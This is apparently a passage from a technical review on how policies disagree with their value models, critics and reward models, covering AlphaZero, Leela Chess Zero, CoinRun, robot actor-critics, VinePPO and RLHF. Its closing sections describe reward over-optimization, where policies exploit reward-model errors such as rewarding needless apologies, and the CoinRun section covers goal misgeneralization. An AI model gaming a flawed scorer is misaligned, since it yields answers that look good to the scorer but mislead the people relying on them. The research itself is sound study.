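A separately trained value model can also guide search, although its success is weak evidence about whether a policy's choices conflict with its own scorer's rankings. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million examples to predict whether a small DeepSeek model would finish a partial solution correctly. Their search extends many partial solutions by 4,096 tokens at a time, keeps the half with the highest values and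 repeats. The final answer comes from a vote weighted by value.

On four sets of high-school competition problems, the small model got 19.4% right with one attempt. A majority vote over 256 attempts reached 39.7% without any scorer. Weighting the votes by the value model's scores raised this to 43.2%, and adding search raised it to 45.7%. The value model therefore contributed 6 of the 26 points that search gained over a single attempt, but someone comparing only those two results would attribute all 26 to it. For a 14-billion-parameter model, search scored 61.0% and a majority vote 59.6%, a difference close to the noise. The value model had learned to predict how a much smaller model would finish, which may explain the weaker result, but this test also used only 64 attempts.

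*ReST-RL* (2025) compared methods using 100 candidates each. Tree search with a value model beat the strongest alternative by 8% to 11% on each of four language models. The alternatives included best-of-n and a tree search guided by a scorer for finished answers, so the advantage came partly from judging unfinished answers. *Merge and Guide* (2025) often got better results from explicit value models than from DPO's implicit reward. It attributes the difference partly to unstable DPO training, because the implicit reward is computed from the policy's probabilities and any flaw in the policy carries over.

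Some developers now build the value head into the deployed system. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) describes a recommendation model that generates a product's identifier token by token. Ordinary decoding favours identifiers with likely beginnings, so the model keeps a small value head for choosing which beginnings to extend.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tested a way of choosing among actions proposed by a robot policy called Pi0.5, with random choice as a control. Choosing with a value estimate read from the frozen policy succeeded in 42.4% of attempts, compared with 36.9% for the random choice and 31.1% for the policy's default action. About half of the gain over the default therefore came from trying something other than the default. The value estimate beat the random choice by 11 points on a plate-pushing task and by 8 on another task, but made no clear difference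 on a third. Choosing with the value estimate also took more than twenty times as long as using the default action.

Scorers for longer tasks miss much of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 attempted each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, five times. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing among the five would have reached 92.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, reached 86.5% as the judge, or 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, three different models each made one attempt. The judge's choices succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the three models on average, 76.8% for the best of them and 84.4% for a perfect judge.

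Kwok and colleagues' judge does well partly because it gives finer scores. In one example, a judge rating two attempts from 1 to 5 gave both the same score in 88 of 100 trials, though only one was correct. They replaced the most likely score with an average over the judge's possible scores and widened the scale to 20 points. The correct attempt then scored higher in 77 trials and lower in 23.

A language model's activations can contain a ranking of actions that its choices don't follow. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to predict how close each move would bring the agent to its goal. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one.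 In less than 2%, the model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first. In a simulated web shop, only the probe picked the best action in 40% to 44% of situations, and only the model did in 8% to 13%.

The probe had an advantage over the models because Luo and colleagues trained it on the right answers and didn't train the models on the task. Its results show that the activations contain enough information to rank the moves, but not that the model itself had ranked them. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A different intervention, based on how the activations change when one action really is better than another, worked better. Combined with the probe, it raised the largest model's average reward in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

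### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a reason why a scorer might capture information that the policy doesn't. They note that a reward model learns from preference pairs, so it can't contain information that the pairs lack. They also prove that if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rankings, and training finds the exact optimum, then RLHF and direct training on the pairs produce the same policy. In practice, though, training with a reward model usually works better.

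An experiment on summarizing Reddit posts compared two ways of training a policy from the same preference pairs, with the same starting model and DPO loss. The first policy was trained directly on the pairs. The second generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The second policy had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. The same method also improved policies that had already been trained directly on the pairs, without any new human labels, so the reward model had learned something from the pairs that the DPO policy hadn't.

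Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary takes a simpler rule than writing one, and that networks learn simple rules from less data. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy producing the route has to know which way to turn at every junction. On this account, learning the reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule.

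Several findings are consistent with this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of n summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Explanations based on the amount or variety of data fit less well. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second approach barely helped.

They then tested two cases in which judging a summary shouldn't be easier than writing one. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. In the other, the reward counted how many words matched a human-written summary in the same order, so a judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The advantage of the second approach shrank to about one percentage point in the first case and disappeared in the second.

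Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. A reward model also can't predict a summary's overlap with a human summary it has never seen, so its rankings may have been too poor to help. All the experiments use small models on one summarization task, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to falsify their hypothesis.

In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, a DPO model judged routes almost perfectly but couldn't write a correct one. This supports the part of the account that says a model can judge well without being able to write well, but it contradicts the argument by Swamy and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward is hard to learn because learning it amounts to learning to write.

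*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared judging with writing directly by having models solve difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so a higher judging score is only weak evidence that a model judges well.

Judging isn't always easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one test on factual questions that found no gap between judging and answering, and other work in which models generated answers better than they checked them. Even where judging is easier, using a judge to write requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any judge can do this by testing one proposal after another, but the compute this takes depends on how rare good proposals are. For essays and other work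 without an exact check, the judge is only approximately right, so using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result.

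## Agents with a separate critic: board games, video games and robot control

A policy is easier to compare with its critic in a small board game than in a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. A tic-tac-toe player has at most nine moves, so a researcher can try each one, run the critic on the resulting position, and compare the values with the policy's probabilities. Nobody knows the true value of a language model's unfinished answer, but tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are solved games, so the researcher can look up the result of perfect play from any position and see whether the policy or the critic is right.

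The one-step test is also simpler in board games. They give no reward until the game ends, and game-playing agents usually train without a reference model, so the researcher can compare the values without adding rewards or penalties.

A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torque on each joint, so nobody can list every action. But critics in robotics usually rate an action together with the situation, so a researcher can use the critic to score a grid of actions and see which gets the highest value. Robotics researchers usually call the policy the *actor*.

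### AlphaZero's policy and value outputs

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs for each position: a probability p for every legal move, and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before moving, AlphaZero uses both outputs to guide a tree search of the kind that PPO-MCTS later adapted for text. The share of visits that each move receives in the search becomes the *search policy* π. When the game ends with result z, training minimizes

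loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search policy, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. No term compares v with p, so the loss doesn't directly penalize a contradiction between them. Suppose the search settles on a winning move, AlphaZero wins the game, and the network had given that move a probability of 90% but the position a value of −0.6. The policy term is only 0.11, while the value term is 2.56. Training one output can still affect the other because they share most of the network.

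Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, call such contradictions policy-value misalignment. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value for every legal position with the true result. With search, AlphaZero soon played perfectly, drawing against a perfect opponent, but its values were much less reliable. In about 4% of positions the squared error was above 3, meaning the network strongly predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training.

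In one position, the policy chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. These outputs conflict on how good the position is, but not necessarily on which move is best, because the value head might still have given its highest value to the position after the winning move.

To compare the two outputs' preferences among moves, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a policy of its own. This one-step lookahead policy tries each legal move a, takes the value of the resulting position s_a, and converts the values into probabilities with a softmax:

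π_v(a) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b)).

Their measure of misalignment is KL(π ‖ π_v), the divergence of the search policy from this lookahead policy.

Tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and Connect Four have too many positions for an exhaustive test, so the researchers looked for positions that had probably been poorly covered in training. They had AlphaZero play 100,000 games of each against itself, forcing it to make the move to which its search policy gave the lowest probability. They kept the endgame positions in which the value's squared error was above 1, which gave them 10,241 positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average divergence was 1.41 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 in Connect Four.

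They then changed the training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chose its move from the lookahead policy instead of the search policy. It also trained on a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position, picking the copy whose value differed most from the original's. On the positions collected earlier, the divergence fell by 76% to 0.327 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and by 56.5% to 0.425 in Connect Four. The average value error fell by 55% and 45%. These positions were chosen because ordinary AlphaZero had misjudged them, so the improvement on typical positions is probably smaller.

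### What the divergence measures

The divergence is a poor measure of how often the value head and the search policy disagree about the best move. Values lie between −1 and 1, so even when the value head assigns 1 to one move and −1 to the others, the softmax still gives the losing moves a good deal of probability. The table gives three invented cases in which the search policy puts all its probability on one move.

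| Legal moves | Value after the chosen move | Value after each other move | Lookahead probability of the chosen move | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 65% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 48% | 0.74 |

In the top row, the search and the value head rank the same move highest, yet the divergence is 0.43. In the middle row, all five moves lead to a draw and the search selects one of them, which gives the highest divergence in the table. Only the bottom row contains a real conflict, and its divergence is less than half that of the middle row. Averages of 1.41 and 0.975 could therefore come from many conflicts or from few.

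One of the experiment's controls supports the same conclusion. Grupen and colleagues trained another version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe games that began from random positions, so that it saw every position many times. It made almost no large value errors, but its divergence was about a quarter higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They take this as evidence that a value function can be accurate and still be inconsistent with the policy. The middle row of the table suggests a less troubling explanation. Many tic-tac-toe positions have several equally good moves, which an accurate value head should rate equally, while the search may visit one of them far more than the rest.

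The measure also uses the search policy instead of the network's own move probabilities. Search looks several moves ahead and uses the true result instead of the value head's estimate when it reaches the end of a game. If the search corrects a position that the value head misjudged, the divergence goes up. The measure therefore partly reflects how much the search corrects the value head, which is the purpose of searching.

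Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), extends the study by testing the policy network alone. Without search, AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe considerably worse. The network trained with the two changes played much better than the ordinary one, but still not perfectly. The ordinary network's perfect results with search had therefore hidden serious faults in both of its outputs.

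### Chess puzzles in which the critic is right

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran a more direct test on a far stronger player, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which is trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied the moves the network chose on its own in puzzles with one clearly best line of play.

The researchers passed the activations from each of the 15 layers in Leela's network through the final policy output to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured another. They call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 that met their criteria for difficulty, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved.

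In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles (about 8,400 positions), the network's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy had chosen. Unlike AlphaZero's divergence, this figure uses the network's own policy and counts only differences in ranking.

The puzzle set can't be used to estimate how often Leela's policy and value head disagree in ordinary play, or how often the value head is wrong when the policy is right, because it contains only positions that the policy got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues also favoured the value head by keeping only puzzles in which the policy gave more than 50% to each later correct move once the earlier ones had been played. The network could therefore find the rest of the winning line after the first move. The value head evaluated the position after that move, while the policy had to find the move from the position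 before it.

Leela's errors occur because its policy network failed to learn its training target, the search's visit counts. The researchers found that in these positions the search would put almost all of its visits on the solution. In language models, by contrast, the training objective itself can require the policy to favour a lower-scoring output, because it penalises moving away from the reference model.

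The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3%, the policy replaced the forcing first move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but overrides the solution in these puzzles. When they altered the activations to counteract it, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the errors, although making play more aggressive would probably help on any set of puzzles that mostly require sacrifices.

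### The end wall in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

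To check whether the critic had made the same mistake, the researchers ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It assigned much higher values to images from the end of a level than to any others, and the coin made no detectable difference. The critic, too, had learned to associate reward with the end of the level instead of the coin.

They then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. In the episode they plot, the critic's value peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. The agent walked straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an agent that tried to stay where the critic's value was highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

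Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic had learned different *proxies*, goals that coincide with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. The actor's proxy was to move right, and the critic's was to reach the wall. They add that such a difference could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

The behaviour is too consistent to be chance, but it is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. As Langosco and colleagues note, PPO's actor learns from the critic's values. An action usually becomes more probable if it leads to a state that the critic rates higher than expected. But PPO makes this adjustment only for states that the agent visits during training, and the actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions during play. In the training levels, a character just left of the wall was about to collect the coin, so the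 critic's forecast of a large reward and the actor's movement to the right were both correct and consistent with each other.

The permeable wall created a situation that neither network had encountered. The critic had no experience of the space beyond the wall, so its lower values there are extrapolations. The actor had learned that moving right was rewarded everywhere else and kept doing so. The test shows that an actor and a critic that agree in training can extrapolate differently, but not that the actor had failed to learn from its critic.

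Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels reduced the original problem, making the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test.

### Robot controllers that stop at a local peak

Many robot controllers train in a way that ties the actor to the critic more directly than PPO does. In the algorithms DDPG and TD3, the critic is a *Q-function*, Q(s,a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The actor μ(s) outputs a single action. Each training step asks the critic in which direction a small change to that action would raise Q, and adjusts the actor's weights φ to move the action that way:

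∇J(φ) = E[ ∇_a Q(s,a) · ∇_φ μ(s) ], with a = μ(s).

This training moves the actor's command in small steps toward higher critic values, so it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Suppose a robot has one motor, which takes commands from −1 to 1. In some state, the critic's values have a peak of 5 at −0.6 and a higher peak of 9 at 0.7, with a dip to 2 at 0. If the actor starts at −0.4, each small step toward a higher value moves the command left until it reaches −0.6, where the slope is zero, and it stays there. The critic gives 0.7 a much higher value, but each training step uses only the slope at the current command.

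In *Actor-Expert*, Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018) warned that gradient updates to the actor tend to get stuck at local maxima of the action values. They proposed sampling many actions from the actor, keeping those with the highest values, and shifting the actor towards them. Because the samples are spread out, some may land on a higher maximum.

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, define the size of the failure in a given state as

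Δ = max_a Q(s,a) − Q(s, μ(s)),

the highest value the critic gives to any action minus the value it gives to the actor's action. In the example with one motor, the gap is 4. A gap of zero means that the actor has found the critic's favourite action, whether or not the critic is right about it.

To create critics with many peaks, they modified standard simulated robots such as Hopper, which has one leg and three joints. Torques worked as usual only if their combination fell within certain randomly placed regions. If Hopper's actor chose any other combination, the simulator applied no torque. Good actions therefore lay in separate regions, with poor ones in between.

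Their remedy trains several actors in turn. The first climbs the critic's values as usual and proposes an action a₀. The second climbs a modified version of the critic,

Ψ(s,a) = max( Q(s,a), Q(s,a₀) ),

in which every value below that of a₀ has been raised to the same level. With a₀ = −0.6 in the example, everything below 5 becomes flat and only the hill around 0.7 remains. An actor on the flat part would have no slope to follow, so the researchers trained an extra network to give a smoothed version of Ψ. A third actor can repeat the process from the better of the first two actions. In the end, the critic rates all the proposals and the robot carries out the one with the highest value.

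In one comparison in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the return (the total reward in an episode) rose from 1,108 to 2,927 and then 3,517 as Jain and colleagues added actors. The time to choose actions about doubled, from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds. Across seven tasks with ten random seeds each, their method also did better than sampling several actions around a single actor's output or training several actors independently. Both alternatives also let the critic choose among proposals, so the advantage came from which actions the extra actors proposed.

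Better returns alone don't prove that a single actor was stuck, since a better actor also collects better data for the critic during training. Jain and colleagues therefore removed two of the three actors from an agent that had learned to perform optimally, leaving the critic unchanged, and performance dropped substantially. The remaining actor had trained on a good critic but still hadn't found the actions the critic rated highest. However, the critic's values were somewhat too optimistic for an agent with one actor, because they assumed that all three would keep proposing actions.

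The problem depends on the task. On the standard versions of the same robots, where all torques work, a single actor did as well as several. But the method sped up learning in three unmodified tasks with a simulated hand: opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen. The researchers suggest that tiny differences in movement can decide whether such a hand grasps an object or drops it, which would give the critic's values many peaks. The largest gaps, however, come from tasks they had designed to produce them.

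### A disagreement on a real controller's value map

In *Adaptive actuation of magnetic soft robots using deep reinforcement learning*, Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022) show an actor missing the action its critic rates highest. Their robots are flexible magnetic strips, 20 millimetres long, that crawl or roll when the surrounding magnetic field changes. They trained controllers with TD3 in simulation and replayed the resulting fields on real strips. At each step, the actor could change the field by up to 0.3 millitesla in each of two directions.

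That gives only two numbers per action, so they could plot the critic's value for every possible action as a heat map and mark the one the actor chose. When one of the crawling robots was at its lowest point, the actor chose +0.3 horizontally and −0.3 vertically, while the critic's value was highest at about −0.15 and −0.3. The actor therefore picked the right vertical change but the wrong sign for the horizontal one. In most of the other states they plotted, the actor's choice was at or near the critic's maximum.

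Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limited accuracy of the actor network, which must use the same weights to produce good actions in every state. A local peak is another possible cause, and a single heat map isn't enough to tell which it was. The robot still crawled successfully, so an actor can miss its critic's best action in some states without failing at the task.

With stronger magnetic fields, separately trained controllers learned two different gaits, and the one that rolled was faster. Yao and colleagues suggest that the controllers had settled on different local optima. The two critics also gave different values to the same actions from the same starting position, so each actor may have followed its own critic well. In that case, the slower gait reflects what its critic had learned rather than a disagreement between actor and critic.

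### Different policies from the same critic

When an actor and critic train together, each affects what the other learns, so it is hard to tell where a gap between them comes from. The cause is easier to isolate in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, because some methods finish training the critic before they start on the policy. Researchers can then derive several policies from the same critic, a step known as *policy extraction*, and any difference in how those policies perform can't come from the critic.

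Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, did this in 15,488 training runs on eight kinds of simulated task. They compared three ways of extracting a policy:

- **Advantage-weighted regression (AWR)** imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. The weight is exp(α · (Q(s,a) − V(s))), where V(s) is the value of the state and α sets how much the advantage matters.
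- **DDPG with behavioural cloning (DDPG+BC)** climbs the critic's values as in ordinary DDPG, with an extra term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.
- **Selection from behaviour candidates (SfBC)** trains a policy to imitate the data, samples several actions from it, and carries out the one with the highest Q. This is best-of-n applied to single actions.

The table shows their scores on five of the sixteen combinations of task and critic, including some where DDPG+BC didn't win. SARSA and IQL are two ways to train the critic.

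| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (cheetah), exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| One-legged hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

With the same kind of critic and the same data, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC raised the score on the cheetah task from 78 to 131 and nearly doubled it on the walker task. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the extraction method often mattered more than the critic.

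AWR's weakness is similar to the reversals in RLHF. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, AWR would choose each action with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(α · advantage). This has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with the recorded behaviour in place of the reference model and α in place of 1/β. If the data contain a poor action 20 times as often as a good one, and the good one's advantage is one point higher, the ideal AWR policy at α = 1 still takes the poor action about seven times as often. A large enough α would reverse this order.

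A larger α can cause overfitting when data are limited. Park and colleagues point out that a recorded action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so the policy learns from only a handful of examples. They observed this overfitting on a small maze dataset. AWR's weights are also all positive, so it can make every recorded action more likely, including bad ones. With few recorded actions per state, an expressive network may memorize them all.

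AWR also stays within the range of the recorded actions. If the data for some state contain torques of 0.2 and 0.6, AWR will output something between them, even if the critic's values keep rising up to 0.8. DDPG+BC can move past 0.6 towards 0.8. This is risky, since the critic has no data on torques of 0.8 and may overestimate their value, but the imitation term limits how far the policy can go. In these tests, the extra freedom usually improved performance.

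### Correcting the actor in new situations

A policy can also match its critic well on the recorded data but fail in situations the data don't cover. Park and colleagues studied this on six tasks by letting trained offline agents keep learning through direct practice. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from those of an expert policy, which they used in place of the unknown optimum.

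In many of the tasks, practice brought the policy closer to the expert only in states the agent itself visited. On states from the original dataset, including ones held out from training, the distance hardly changed while performance improved. The offline policies had apparently learned about as much as they could about the situations in their data. Their remaining errors came from new situations, often ones that their own earlier actions had led to.

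If the critic copes better than the policy with these situations, an agent could use it to correct the policy while acting. Park and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, and kept the critic frozen in both. In on-the-fly policy extraction, the agent takes the policy's action and moves it a short distance in the direction that raises Q:

a ← a + β · ∇_a Q(s,a).

Here β is only a step size. If the policy proposes a torque of 0.40, the slope of Q is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the robot applies 0.45. This adjustment doesn't change the training. Their other method, test-time training, keeps updating the policy's weights to raise Q in the states the agent encounters, with a penalty for moving away from the original offline policy.

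On eight tasks, they compared both methods with the ordinary IQL policy and with SfBC. Both improved performance on many of the tasks, often by a wide margin. Since the critic had received no new data, the gains must have come from information already in the critic that the policy had not used. In those tasks, the slope of the critic's values was a useful guide even in states where the policy had chosen poor actions.

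This is a better result than Liu and colleagues got with a chatbot, whose reward fell when PPO's value head chose each token. The robot's correction is a much smaller change. It keeps the action close to the policy's proposal, so the critic only has to estimate whether slightly more or less torque would help. Such a small correction also can't move an actor from the wrong peak to the right one. In the example with one motor, the slope at −0.6 is zero, so the correction wouldn't change the command.

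## Which side is mistaken when scorer and policy disagree

Leela's value head usually preferred the right move in the chess puzzles that its policy failed. The researchers could tell because every puzzle has a known solution, but most disagreements have no known answer to check against. Suppose a language model is partway through a math problem and could continue with step A, B or C. The policy gives these steps probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the value head predicts success rates of 55%, 62% and 50%. To find out which is right, a researcher can have the policy finish the solution many times from each step and count the correct answers. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. The table gives three invented results.

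| Correct after A | Correct after B | Correct after C | Mistaken side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 45% | The policy, which favours A |
| 66% | 50% | 45% | The value head, which favours B |
| 50% | 48% | 70% | Both |

When the policy and the value head favour different steps, exactly one of them is right if those steps are the only options and one is better. Both can be wrong about the best step only if there is a third option. The policy and the value head can also favour the same bad step, but a search for disagreements will not find that case.

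The measured success rates are uncertain too. With 256 rollouts per step and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for one step and 4.4 for the difference between two steps. The value head predicted a gap of 7 points between A and B, and a researcher would need about 400 rollouts from each step to distinguish a gap that small from zero.

Rollouts measure exactly what a value head should predict, but they are a less complete test of the policy. A step might begin an elegant proof that this policy can't finish. Even when rollouts correctly identify the better of two steps, the penalty for moving away from the reference model may have required the policy to favour the worse one. For answers that no program can check, fresh human judgments replace rollouts. The judges shouldn't see the scores, and each pair of answers needs several judges because people often disagree.

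### Value heads in language-model reasoning

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a value network from PPO training could identify the best next step in a solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, used 256 rollouts to measure each one's success rate, and checked whether the value network gave its highest value to the best step. The network's accuracy stayed near chance (20%) for most of training and improved only slightly.

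Explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that a network's forecasts account for, is a standard check of value networks. These networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which had suggested they were good, but a network can score that high just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A network that outputs 0.95 at every step of the easy problems and 0.05 at every step of the hard ones explains 81% of the variance, yet it can't rank any two steps in the same problem.

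Estimates from a much smaller set of rollouts, nine by default, picked the best of the five steps with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough to rank even though most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success. The value network's errors grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized familiar openings and couldn't generalize to the more varied steps that followed.

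VinePPO replaces the value network's forecasts with the average result of these rollouts and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the training steps for the smaller model and just over a third for the larger one. Rollouts make each step slower, but training still took less time overall. The value network's errors had therefore been holding the policy back.

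The policies trained with PPO still improved because they also learn from the final reward. In the simplest version of PPO, the value network's forecast is only a baseline, so it can't favour one next token over another. Over thousands of solutions, the policy learns to prefer steps that often lead to correct answers, even if the value network can't identify those steps.

A policy trained this way can be better at choosing the next step than its own value head. This would help explain why the chatbot's reward fell when PPO's value head chose each token. Similarly, AlphaZero with search played tic-tac-toe perfectly despite serious errors in its values. *VinePPO* didn't test how often the step the policy gave the highest probability was the best of the five, so the size of the policy's advantage is unknown.

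In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested a critic on a different task, telling whether success had become more or less likely between two points in one solution, and it did no better than chance. A value head can do well on this test and badly on Kazemnejad and colleagues', or the reverse. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% now and would be 70% after step A or 60% after step B. A head that predicts 50% now, 45% after A and 40% after B ranks the steps correctly but gets both directions wrong. A head that predicts 50% now, 55% after A and 65% after B gets both directions right but ranks the steps incorrectly.

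The policy changes during training, so what a critic has to predict changes too. Wang and colleagues therefore froze the policy and trained two standard critics and their redesigned one on its solutions. The standard critics stayed near chance, and the redesigned one did only slightly better. Even when they counted only changes that stood out from the noise in the rollouts, the standard critics reached about 51% and the redesigned one 53.9%. Neither the changing policy nor noisy measurement can therefore explain most of the failure.

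The redesign uses Bayes' rule. For a fixed policy and a reward of 0 or 1, each new token t changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(t | success) / P(t | failure)],

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. If a token is twice as common in solutions that go on to succeed as in those that fail, it doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance to 67%. The redesigned critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up. It still has to learn these changes from final results alone, which may be why the improvement was so small.

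### Reward models and human judges

*It Takes Two* compared a reward model with human judges on 1,000 prompts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The paper reports a mismatch between the two of 35% in its abstract and about 40% in its main text.

The policies only supplied the answers, and nobody checked which answer either policy gave a higher probability. The paper still describes this as a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy.

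Part of the mismatch may also come from variation among people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate human raters' votes. Of 300,000 simulated votes, 33.6% went to the lower-scoring answer, so even a reward model that reproduced that model's scores perfectly would have conflicted with about a third of the votes. The rate depends on how similar the answers are, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 35% to 40%.

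Two other results in *It Takes Two* are better evidence that the reward model made mistakes. The reward model could tell good reference answers from worse ones on the same kind of prompt, so its difficulty was with the answers the policies wrote. The policy also improved significantly when the researchers repeated the training without the prompts on which the reward model and the judges disagreed.

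Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, had a policy write ten programs for each of 164 coding problems and compared a reward model's scores with the programs' correctness. High and low scores were more reliable than middling ones. If this holds for other reward models, the reward model is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with the policy over two answers with middling scores than when it rates one very high and the other very low.

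Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to decide which answers PPO should learn from. They grouped answers with similar scores and measured how much of the variance in the groups' average correctness the scores explained. One version, which kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, raised this share from 0.89 to 0.95. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer lowered it to 0.45. The top answers all have similar scores, which leaves less variation to explain, but the result also suggests that a reward model may be a poor guide to correctness among the answers it scores highest.

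### Why following the scorer first helps and then harms

Training pushes the policy toward answers the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality of the policy's answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard for answer quality. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimization.

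They found a formula for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gain is

R = d · (a − b · d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2 (invented values), choosing the best of 16 answers gains 0.99 points, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

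Random errors in the scores explain part of the gap between score and quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point above average in true quality, because error accounts for the other point. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of error can make quality rise less than the score but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must also be other errors.

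Systematic errors can do more damage. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy that followed this scorer closely enough would apologize even when it had done nothing wrong. If the policy still ranked a plain, correct answer above an apologetic one, the scorer would be the mistaken side.

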